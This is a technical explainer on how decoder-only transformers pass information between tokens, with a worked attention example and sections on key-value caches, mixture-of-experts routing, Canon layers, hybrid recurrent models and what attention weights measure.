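# Attention as the path between tokens in decoder-only transformers, and what attention patterns reveal

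## How a decoder-only transformer predicts the next token

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Tokens* are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Almost all of the leading open language models are decoder-only transformers. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

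It is hard to believe that a model could predict every next token just by tallying which words tend to follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes and rejects the suspicion that tallying would be enough. After "Bob is hungry, so ...", the ending "he goes to the canteen" is sensible and "the canteen is closed" is odd. After "Bob is hungry, but ...", the reverse is true. This example is lightly adapted from *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025), which builds a test from such pairs. The model receives both endings and has to choose one, and only the connecting word changes between the two versions of the unfinished sentence. To choose well, the model has to use both the connecting word and "hungry", since "Bob is tired, so ..." needs a different ending.

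Changing the small word changes the *discourse relation*, the way two stretches of text connect. "So" presents the second clause as a result of the first, while "but" presents it as contrary to what the first would lead the reader to expect. Linguists call the two clauses the arguments of the relation and the word that signals it a *connective*. Writers often leave the connective out. In "Bob is hungry. He goes to the canteen." the reader has to infer the "so", which *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual test of how models follow discourse, treats as an implicit connective. Even a written connective can be ambiguous. *Unpacking Ambiguity* (2025) points out that "since" can signal a cause or a time.

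Schools of linguistics disagree about how many discourse relations there are and what to call them. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged the labels of four schools into 17 classes, including causal, temporal and adversative (which covers both contrast and concession). They also argued that any prediction that relies on discourse has to involve attention, because attention layers provide the only connections between the next prediction and earlier tokens. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of how the transformer works.

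### From tokens to vectors and back

Each token occupies one *position* in the input, and every position has its own column of internal states. The model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector of $d$ numbers from a table $W_E$ that has one row per vocabulary entry. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used $d = 512$. In large models, $d$ can be in the tens of thousands.

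The embedding is the first state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at a position to which every later component adds its output. The term and this view of the transformer come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because components only add to the stream, whatever one of them puts there stays unless another adds its negative.

The additions come in layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, as a row vector. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer with $H$ attention heads then computes

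$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

The attention term takes in the vectors at positions 1 to $i$. The MLP term takes in one vector, the one at position $i$.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the stream at the final position $n$ by an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. The result is a list $z = x_n^{L} W_U$ with one number, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

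$$P(\text{next token} = w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The same pass produces a prediction at every position. Training can use all of them, but continuing the text uses only the last. Any information about Bob or his hunger that is to affect the word after "so" must therefore be in the vector at "so" by the time the model makes that prediction. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which embeds the current token and then unembeds it. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given "Bob is hungry, so", it would predict the next word from "so" alone.

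### One attention head

An *attention head* takes a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current one. It has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each position's residual stream into shorter vectors of length $d_h$, namely a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The head compares the query of the position it is updating, $i$, with the key of each position $j$ it might draw on. The comparison is a dot product, scaled down by the square root of the vectors' length:

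$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j > i$$

This number is the *attention score*. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the dot product because they suspected that large values would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so with heads of length 64, as in their model, a typical product would be about 8 in size. The minus infinity is the *causal mask*. It must exclude later positions because, in training, they contain the tokens the model is learning to predict.

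A softmax over the scores gives the *attention weights*, and the weights mix the values. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, then carries the mix back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

For a given $i$, the weights are positive and sum to one, so the mix is a weighted average. The full table of $a_{ij}$ for one head on one text is the head's *attention pattern*. Terminology varies in the literature. Eichin and colleagues use "attention scores" for the numbers after the softmax, as do Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. Below, "score" always means the number before the softmax.

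A small example makes the formulas concrete. Shorten the text to three tokens, "Bob", "hungry" and "so", and let the residual stream have two dimensions. The numbers are invented and describe no real head. Let the incoming vectors be (1, 0) for "Bob", (0, 1) for "hungry" and (1, 1) for "so", and let the matrices be

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

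The query at "so" is (1, 1). Here is what happens when the head updates that position:

| Position | Key | Query · key | Score (÷ √2) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.07 | (2, 0) |
| hungry | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.62 | (0, 1) |
| so | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | (2, 1) |

The weighted mix of the values is 0.07 × (2, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 1) + 0.31 × (2, 1) = (0.76, 0.93). In this example $W_O$ swaps the two components, so the head's output is (0.93, 0.76), and adding it to the stream at "so" gives (1.93, 1.76). As shorthand for this arithmetic, researchers would say that "so" attends mostly to "hungry", or that it reads from "hungry".

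The other two rows of the pattern are computed the same way. "Bob" can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1. "Hungry" puts a weight of 0.20 on "Bob" and 0.80 on itself. If we replace "so" with "but" and suppose that its vector is (1, −1), the last row changes to 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73, and the weight on "hungry" drops sharply. The rows for "Bob" and "hungry" don't change, because the mask prevents those tokens from attending to the third.

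The dot product itself does not depend on how far apart two tokens are, so designers have to supply word order separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Many current models instead use rotary embeddings, which alter the queries and keys according to position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

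### Where to attend and what to copy

The four matrices do two separable jobs, and substituting the definitions into the formulas brings this out. For any position the mask allows,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices appear only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which Elhage and colleagues call the *QK circuit*. The value and output matrices appear only as $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, which they call the *OV circuit*. (They write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of the matrices.) The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from there and in what form.

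In the example,

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The OV circuit turns the vector (0, 1) at "hungry" into (1, 0) regardless of the attention weight on "hungry", which only scales the contribution. Doubling every entry of $W_V$ would double the head's output without changing any of its attention weights.

A layer has many heads, eight in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the heads' outputs end to end into one long vector, then multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that you get the same result by cutting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the products. That is why the layer equation above could use a sum over heads, and why it makes sense to study one head at a time.

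### What stays within a position

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual streams at each position, and let $A$ be a head's attention pattern. The head's output for the whole text is then $A X W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ transforms each position's row separately and $A$ combines rows from different positions.

An MLP layer has no counterpart to $A$. Leaving out the constant terms that some models add, its classic form is

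$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = g\left(x_i W_{\text{in}}\right) W_{\text{out}}$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ widens the vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), $g$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ narrows it again. Current models usually add a second, gating product inside the brackets, which also involves $x_i$ alone. The same matrices serve every position. In the example, the MLP layer at "so" receives the pair (1.93, 1.76) and nothing else. If some other sentence happened to bring the stream to the same pair, the layer would return the same output. This is no minor component, either: by Tarasov and colleagues' estimate, MLP layers typically hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

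Normalization also works on each position separately, using only the numbers in that position's vector. LayerNorm, the older variant, takes the $d$ numbers, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, about 1.8 for the pair above. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each attention or MLP layer had added its output. Modern models instead normalize the input to each of these layers, so a real head computes its queries, keys and values from normalized vectors, a step the worked example leaves out.

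### The key-value cache

When a model generates text, it doesn't need to recompute earlier positions, because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing anything there. Earlier positions appear in the formula for output $i$ only through their keys and values, so the new position needs just these two vectors from each of them, per head and layer. Implementations therefore store the keys and values in a *key-value cache*. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two resulting phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In *decode*, it processes one new token at a time, appends that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the token's query with all the stored keys.

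The cache thus stores everything that later positions can read. For "Bob is hungry," the cache is identical whether "so" or "but" comes next, provided the text before it is the same. A program could compute the cache once and use it for both continuations, which would differ only from the connective onward.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer, so the cache never includes what the final layer adds at "hungry". That addition helps predict the token right after "hungry", and it can influence later text only if a program picks a token from that prediction and appends it.

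The cache takes up a lot of memory. For a text of $T$ tokens, it holds $2 \times L \times T \times H_{KV} \times d_h$ numbers, where $H_{KV}$ is the number of heads with their own keys and values. With 32 layers, 8 such heads of length 128 and two bytes per number, the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Some variants of attention store less. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. *Multi-head latent attention* stores one compressed vector per token and layer and reconstructs each head's keys and values from it. In both variants, each head still computes its own weights with a softmax over scores.

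Once a head has used its attention weights, the model no longer needs them to generate text, but researchers can record them, along with any other internal value, to study what information they contain. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on these values to predict some property of the input, such as whether the relation between two clauses is causal or adversative. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the values carry enough information to recover the property, though the model itself may not use it.

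## Why earlier tokens reach the prediction through attention, and the exceptions

Eichin and colleagues trained their probes on attention patterns rather than on other internal values, and they gave an argument for that choice. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Attention layers are the only links between the next-token prediction and earlier positions in the text.
2. A discourse relation holds between two stretches of text, so a prediction that relies on the relation has to combine information from both.
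3. Any such prediction must therefore involve attention.
4. Attention patterns are therefore a reasonable place to look for discourse information.

Eichin and colleagues recommended attention weights because the weights take little compute to record and the method scales to many models. They added that they do not assume all discourse processing happens in attention layers. MLP layers can also do a great deal of processing on the information attention has brought to a position.

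The claim about two stretches of text holds if it is read carefully. In "Bob is hungry, so ...", the connective is the last token, and its own vector can already signal that a result is coming, but the model cannot get what the result follows from out of "so" alone. At the next word, "he", the connective is an earlier token too, and in "Bob is hungry. He goes ..." no single word signals the relation. A prediction can also be right without relying on the relation. If a story has already mentioned the canteen three times, "canteen" is a fair guess after either "so" or "but".

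Attention must be involved, but attention patterns will show this only if the weights vary with the discourse relation, which they need not do. Suppose a head's query matrix $W_Q$ is all zeros. Every score is then 0, and position $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier position, whatever the text. The head still copies information. With the values from the earlier worked example, its average at "so" is (1.33, 0.67), and replacing "hungry" with a different word would generally change that average without changing the pattern. A softmax also never returns exactly zero, so every prediction after the first token involves attention to earlier positions to some degree, whether or not discourse matters to it. The argument gives a good reason to look at attention patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that they will show the discourse relation.

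### Blocking attention to earlier positions

Everything above depends on the claim that attention is the only link between tokens. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *sequence mixer* for a component that combines information from different positions, and *channel mixer* for one that combines the numbers within one position's vector. In a standard transformer, attention is the only sequence mixer, which we can prove by removing it from the layer equations and examining what remains.

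If we set the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $j < i$ in every head and layer, as the causal mask does for $j > i$, the softmax at position $i$ has only one term left, so $a_{ii} = 1$. We claim that, for every layer $l$, the vector $x_i^l$ then depends only on the token at position $i$ and on $i$ itself.

This is true before the first layer, because $x_i^0$ is the token's embedding, plus a position vector in models that add one. Now suppose it is true of $x_i^{l-1}$. With attention blocked, layer $l$ computes

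$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} x_i^{l-1}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

The right-hand side uses nothing from other positions, so the claim also holds for $x_i^l$. Normalization, which the equations omit, doesn't change this. By induction, the claim holds at the last layer $L$, so the logits $x_n^L W_U$ depend only on the last token and its position. In a model with rotary embeddings, the logits depend only on the token, because rotary embeddings act only on queries and keys, and the one remaining attention weight is 1 for any queries and keys.

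In the worked example, the blocked head at "so" returns (1, 2) and the stream there becomes (2, 3), no matter what the first two tokens are. In the full sentence, "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is tired, so" end with the same token in the same place, so the blocked model returns the same probabilities for both and can't prefer the canteen for one and bed for the other. It could still predict differently after "so" than after "but", because each is the current token when the model makes that prediction. But after "so he goes to the", it would predict from "the" alone. All its layers together would be equivalent to a table of which token tends to follow which, the same thing that Elhage and colleagues' transformer without layers can learn.

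The block has to come before the softmax. If someone zeroed the weights on earlier positions after the softmax, information about the earlier tokens would still leak through a position's attention to itself. The weight that "so" gives to itself, 0.31 in the worked example, has the exponentials of all the earlier scores in its denominator. Replacing "hungry" with another word would change the denominator, and therefore the weight and the output.

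### Information routes

If changing "hungry" to "tired" changes the prediction after "so", the change must have travelled along at least one attention edge. An *information route* is a chain of attention edges and residual connections along which a change in an earlier token can alter a later prediction. The shortest routes have one attention edge, with a head at "so" attending directly to "hungry". A route can also pass through a *relay position*, such as the comma. A head at the comma might attend to "hungry" in layer 3, and a head at "so" might attend to the comma in layer 10. The attention weight from "so" to "hungry" could then be close to zero in every layer.

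The worked example shows the first step of a relay. When the head updates "hungry", it puts a weight of 0.20 on "Bob". The stream at "hungry" becomes (0.80, 1.39), but it would be (1, 1) if attention to "Bob" were blocked. A head in the next layer that attended only to "hungry" would pick up this influence from "Bob" along with the other information at that position.

The induction extends to the case where we block enough edges that no route leads from an earlier position $j$ to the final position. We go through the layers as before, but follow only the vectors that no route from $j$ reaches. Each is computed from other such vectors, so the token at $j$ cannot affect the prediction. Blocking only the direct edges from "so" to "hungry" proves much less, because routes through other positions stay open, and a deep model has a great many of them.

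Depth limits the routes between positions. A head in layer $l$ computes its keys and values from $x_j^{l-1}$, so it can use only what position $j$ had computed by the end of layer $l-1$. If the model first computes information about Bob's hunger in layer 20 at the position of "hungry", heads at "so" can use it only from layer 21 onward, even if the model finished processing "hungry" long before it reached "so". Each attention layer also allows at most one step from position to position, so a route in a 32-layer model has at most 32 steps.

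Training may not produce a route between tokens even when the architecture has room for one. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, then tested them on a very simple two-step question. Three statements give people's birth years, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gets 33.3 percent. Thirty-two layers leave plenty of room for two lookups in a row, but the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached only about 50 percent, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the context included 500 tokens of background text.

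### Generated text as a way back to the first layer

All of this applies to a single pass through the model. When a model generates text, the next pass embeds the newly chosen token at layer 0 of a new position. Information from the final layer can thus re-enter at the bottom of the network, which the key-value cache does not allow.

The new token is the current token of the next pass, so the model can use it without attention. Suppose the model has written "so he goes to the canteen". Bob's hunger can then affect later text through the word "canteen", even if no head attends to "hungry" again. The model still needed attention to use "hungry" in the pass that chose "canteen". If attention is blocked in every pass, each new token depends only on the one before it (and perhaps on its position), so only the prompt's last token can affect what follows.

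This channel is narrow, because one choice from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens carries at most 15 bits, while a residual stream holds thousands of numbers. But a model can use it repeatedly. In *chain of thought*, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Allen-Zhu (2025), in an earlier part of the same series, gave the example of a model that can do 4 steps of reasoning internally and gets through 32 steps by writing out 8 such stages. The channel doesn't affect the argument about discourse, because Eichin and colleagues ran existing text through each model in one pass and ignored the outputs, so no generated token could carry information in their experiment.

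### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many current models replace the MLP layer with a *mixture of experts*, a set of separate MLPs of which each token uses only a few. A small component called the router scores every expert for every token. In the usual scheme, the $K$ experts that score highest for a token process it, and the layer computes

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\, \text{FFN}_i(u_t)$$

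where $u_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $\text{FFN}_i$ is expert $i$, and $g_{i,t}$ is the router's score if expert $i$ is among the top $K$ for this token and 0 otherwise. The scores depend on $u_t$ alone. The layer is then just a complicated channel mixer, and the proof goes through unchanged.

Some routing schemes make one token's processing depend on other tokens without using attention. Under *expert-choice routing*, each expert processes the tokens in a chunk of text that score highest for it, up to a fixed number. This gives all experts the same number of tokens to process. But it also means that whether an expert processes "so" depends on how "Bob", "hungry" and even the tokens after "so" score for that expert.

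Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out how much information such assignments could carry. If a layer has $N$ experts and a token uses $K$ of them on average, with $R = K/N$, the capacity is more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and 2 per token, that comes to 5.6 bits per layer, and to just over 50 bits for a model with nine such layers. Identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15. The 50 bits are a calculated capacity, and the amount that a trained model really passes along may be far smaller.

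Wang and colleagues tested whether a model learns to use the leak by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with different chunk sizes. A small chunk should make it easier to infer a token's neighbours from its assignment. With chunks of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training text, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10 percent. The abnormal drop went away when they shuffled the tokens across chunks before the selection, so that a token's assignment could no longer reveal its neighbours. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use the leak. The leaked information came from later tokens, which the causal mask is meant to exclude and which don't exist yet when a model generates text.

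Capacity limits have a milder effect. To avoid overloading an expert, many implementations cap the number of tokens it can process in a batch, the group of texts that the hardware handles together. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for the cap:

$$B_e = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts per token, $B$ the number of texts in the batch, $T$ the number of tokens in each text, $n$ the number of experts, and $C$ a factor that sets how much spare room the experts have. With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and $C = 1$, each expert has room for two tokens. If "Bob", "is" and "hungry" all score highest for the same expert, and the router goes through the text in order, "Bob" and "is" take both places. The router either sends "hungry" to another expert or drops it, in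 which case the residual connection passes its vector on unchanged. With another name in place of "Bob", there might have been room for "hungry". The tokens that fill an expert may also come from an unrelated text in the same batch.

A position affected in this way gets or misses a certain expert's output depending on whether a place was free, which carries almost no information about whether Bob was hungry. A model seems very unlikely to do much discourse processing this way. The effect is also easy to avoid. Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, sets no cap by default.

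### Canon layers

Some designers have added links between neighbouring positions on purpose. In a standard transformer, even a token that only needs to know the word before it has to get it through attention. Allen-Zhu considered this wasteful and proposed *Canon layers*, named after the musical form in which overlapping voices repeat a melody. A Canon layer adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

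$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number, so each of the $m$ numbers in a vector has its own four learned weights. This operation is a short convolution that uses the same weights for every input, whereas attention computes new weights for each one.

If "Bob is hungry, so" is five tokens, counting the comma, then "hungry" is two places before "so", close enough for a single Canon layer to reach. "Bob" is four places back and takes two layers. Even with all attention to earlier positions blocked, the vector at "so" would still depend on "hungry", so the proof fails here at its induction step.

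Allen-Zhu's full recipe has Canon operations at four points in every layer: before the attention layer, on its queries, keys and values, before the MLP layer, and inside it. Each reaches three positions back, for a total of 12 per layer. By this count, information could travel at most 384 tokens in a 32-layer model with every attention edge to an earlier position blocked. Little would probably survive that many fixed, blurring steps, but a few steps are enough to carry information between adjacent clauses.

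Canon layers also loosen the constraint on depth. The operation before the MLP layer acts after the attention layer has added its output, so a position can use what attention has just brought to its neighbour in the same layer. This helps with recall. Suppose a text contains a name followed by a number, then the name again, and the model has to predict the number. A head at the second occurrence of the name has to find the number, but in a standard transformer the vector at the number contains no information about the preceding name until an attention layer adds it, whereas a Canon layer can add it directly.

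The benefits also appear in larger models. Allen-Zhu compared Llama-style transformers with and without Canon layers at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At each size, even the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Canon versions also used rotary embeddings on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so these results reflect both changes together.

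Two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since adopted short convolutions. Inkling applies them to keys and values, and Marin applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of attention and MLP layers before adding those outputs to the residual stream. An MLP layer's contribution at "so" can therefore include some of what the same layer computed at "hungry", and attention patterns don't show this transfer.

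### Recurrent state in place of an attention pattern

By far the most important exception today is the *hybrid model*, which keeps softmax attention in some layers and replaces it in the others with something cheaper. Usually that is *linear attention*, which drops the softmax. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, describe a simple version that they used in two hybrid models. Each head keeps a matrix $S$, its *recurrent state*, and updates it at every token:

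$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

The product $k_t^{\top} v_t$ is a matrix that stores the value under its key, and the constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes older entries fade. The output is the query times the state, which is the head's only record of past tokens.

With the keys, values and query from the worked example and $\lambda = 0.5$, the state develops as follows:

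$$S_{\text{Bob}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S_{\text{hungry}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S_{\text{so}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2.5 & -1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query (1, 1) then gives the output (1.5, 2). Information from "hungry" has reached "so" without any softmax and without any attention weight.

Substituting the update into itself shows how this relates to ordinary attention:

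$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \lambda^{t-s} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

The factors in front of the values can serve as attention weights, and a researcher could compute them and put them in a table. In the example, they are −0.25 for "Bob", 1 for "hungry" and 1 for "so". But they are not shares of a total, because one is negative and they add up to 1.75 instead of 1. A model also never computes them when generating text.

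Other versions differ mainly in how they update the state. In Mamba-2, which comes from a line of work on *state-space models*, the fading factor $\alpha_t$ depends on the current input. Gated DeltaNet goes further:

$$S_t = \alpha_t \left(I - \beta_t k_t^{\top} k_t\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t^{\top} v_t$$

Before writing the new value, the update removes part of what the state already stores under the same key, and $\beta_t$ controls how much it removes. The amount of "hungry" left in the state at "so" therefore depends on the keys of all the tokens in between.

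The state stays the same size however long the text gets. With keys and values of length 128, a head's state has 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary cache. This saves a lot of memory on long texts, but recall is poorer. Allen-Zhu asked models for a birth year stated somewhere in a passage of background text. At only 500 tokens, every purely recurrent model did worse than transformers of the same size, even the recurrent models that matched or beat those transformers on standard benchmarks. The usual remedy is to keep a few softmax layers. Han and colleagues put one after every four linear layers in their smaller model and one after every seven in the larger, so each model has four softmax layers.

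### Which open models are hybrids

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, five of which have layers with a recurrent state. The table adds Solar Open 2, whose layout comes from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Layers with recurrent state | Softmax layers |
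|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4, sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45, sparse |
| Solar Open 2 | 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

In sparse attention, each query attends to only a selection of the earlier positions. The other six models on Tan and colleagues' list, among them DeepSeek-V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and K2-Horizon, use some form of softmax attention in every layer, though it is often sparse or limited to recent tokens. All eleven models keep at least some softmax layers. Tan and colleagues classified 17 of the 27 model releases they examined from 2026 as "hybrids", up from 9 of 25 in the previous two years, but they also use that label for models that mix different kinds of softmax attention, so these counts can include models with softmax attention in every layer.

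Kimi (2026) describes a further change in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model selectively retrieves the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding up every layer's output. This changes how information moves up through the layers, unlike the recurrent state, which changes how it moves from token to token.

Li and colleagues built an experimental model, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, that can switch between softmax attention and recurrence partway through a text. Its layers use the same keys and values to maintain both an ordinary cache and a recurrent state, and either one can supply the output at a given token. The model recalled information about as well as a comparable transformer while using softmax attention for fewer than 10 percent of the tokens, so there would be no attention pattern to record at the rest.

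### How the two kinds of layer divide a lookup

Recall depends on the softmax layers, but Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers also contribute more than background. They gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood", then asked about one of them. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers, with one softmax layer after every three linear recurrent layers. When they cut the network off after successive layers, it chose among the eight values no better than chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer, and it began to find the answer.

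The three linear layers just before it determined which pair it found. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and replaced those layers' output at the last position in the second run with their output from the first. In 99 percent of cases, the model then answered the question from the first prompt. Doing the same with any other block of linear layers had no effect.

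They then traced where those layers got the information. Copying only their recurrent state from one run to the other, just before the last token, also redirected the answer 99 percent of the time. Copying only the vectors entering the block at the last position never did. So the recurrent state had carried the identity of the word in question forward through the text. Further tests showed that these layers mainly affect the query in layer 19 and hardly affect the keys of the listed pairs.

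When Zeng and colleagues switched off the linear attention in the three layers, the weight that layer 19 put on the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly, because later softmax layers found the pair instead. In a smaller hybrid from another family, Granite 4.0 with 1 billion parameters, the same intervention reduced accuracy to zero. In larger Qwen3.5 models, several blocks of linear layers share the work. The task is a simple lookup, far easier than telling a cause from a contrast, but the division of labour between linear and softmax layers appeared in two model families with different kinds of recurrent state.

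In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then tested whether they could find an item planted in a text of 256,000 tokens. One model's success rate fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent. The researchers then restored the original query and key matrices in the softmax layers and kept all the other fine-tuned weights. In another model of the same type, this raised accuracy on a harder version of the test from 65.4 to 76.4 percent. Long-range recall in these models evidently depends on where a few softmax layers attend. That fits with Zeng and colleagues' result, since a query matrix can only act on the vector it receives, and in a hybrid the recurrent layers help produce that vector.

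Eichin and colleagues probed Qwen2.5, which has softmax attention in every layer. A similar study of Qwen3.5-9B would have attention patterns from only 8 of the 32 layers. In Zeng and colleagues' task, those patterns would show layer 19 attending to "mango=wood", but not how "mango" got from the question to the position where the model answers.

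## What an attention weight measures

In a layer with softmax attention, a researcher can record every weight, and it is tempting to read each one as the amount of information passing between two positions. But a weight is only a multiplier. What a head adds at position $i$ on account of position $j$ is a vector:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, f_j, \qquad f_j = x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $f_j$ is the *projected value*, the value vector $v_j$ multiplied by $W_O$. The *contribution* $c_{ij}$ depends on both the attention weight and the projected value. Its effect on the prediction also depends on how the rest of the model processes it.

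### Weight, contribution and effect

Weight, contribution and effect can each rank positions differently. Many models place a special start token before every text. Suppose a head at "so" puts a weight of 0.9 on the start token and 0.1 on "hungry", with these invented projected values:

| Position | Weight | Projected value | Its norm (length) | Contribution | Its norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
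| start token | 0.9 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |
| hungry | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

"Hungry" has a ninth of the start token's weight but adds more than five times as much to the head's output. The earlier worked example showed a smaller mismatch between weight and contribution. The head at "so" put a weight of 0.62 on "hungry" and 0.31 on "so" itself. Because the value vector at "so" was longer, its contribution had a norm of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for "hungry".

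To get from a contribution to an effect, we have to ask which prediction we care about. Leaving aside later layers and the final normalization, a contribution changes the difference between the logits of two tokens $w$ and $w'$ by

$$c_{ij} \cdot (u_w - u_{w'})$$

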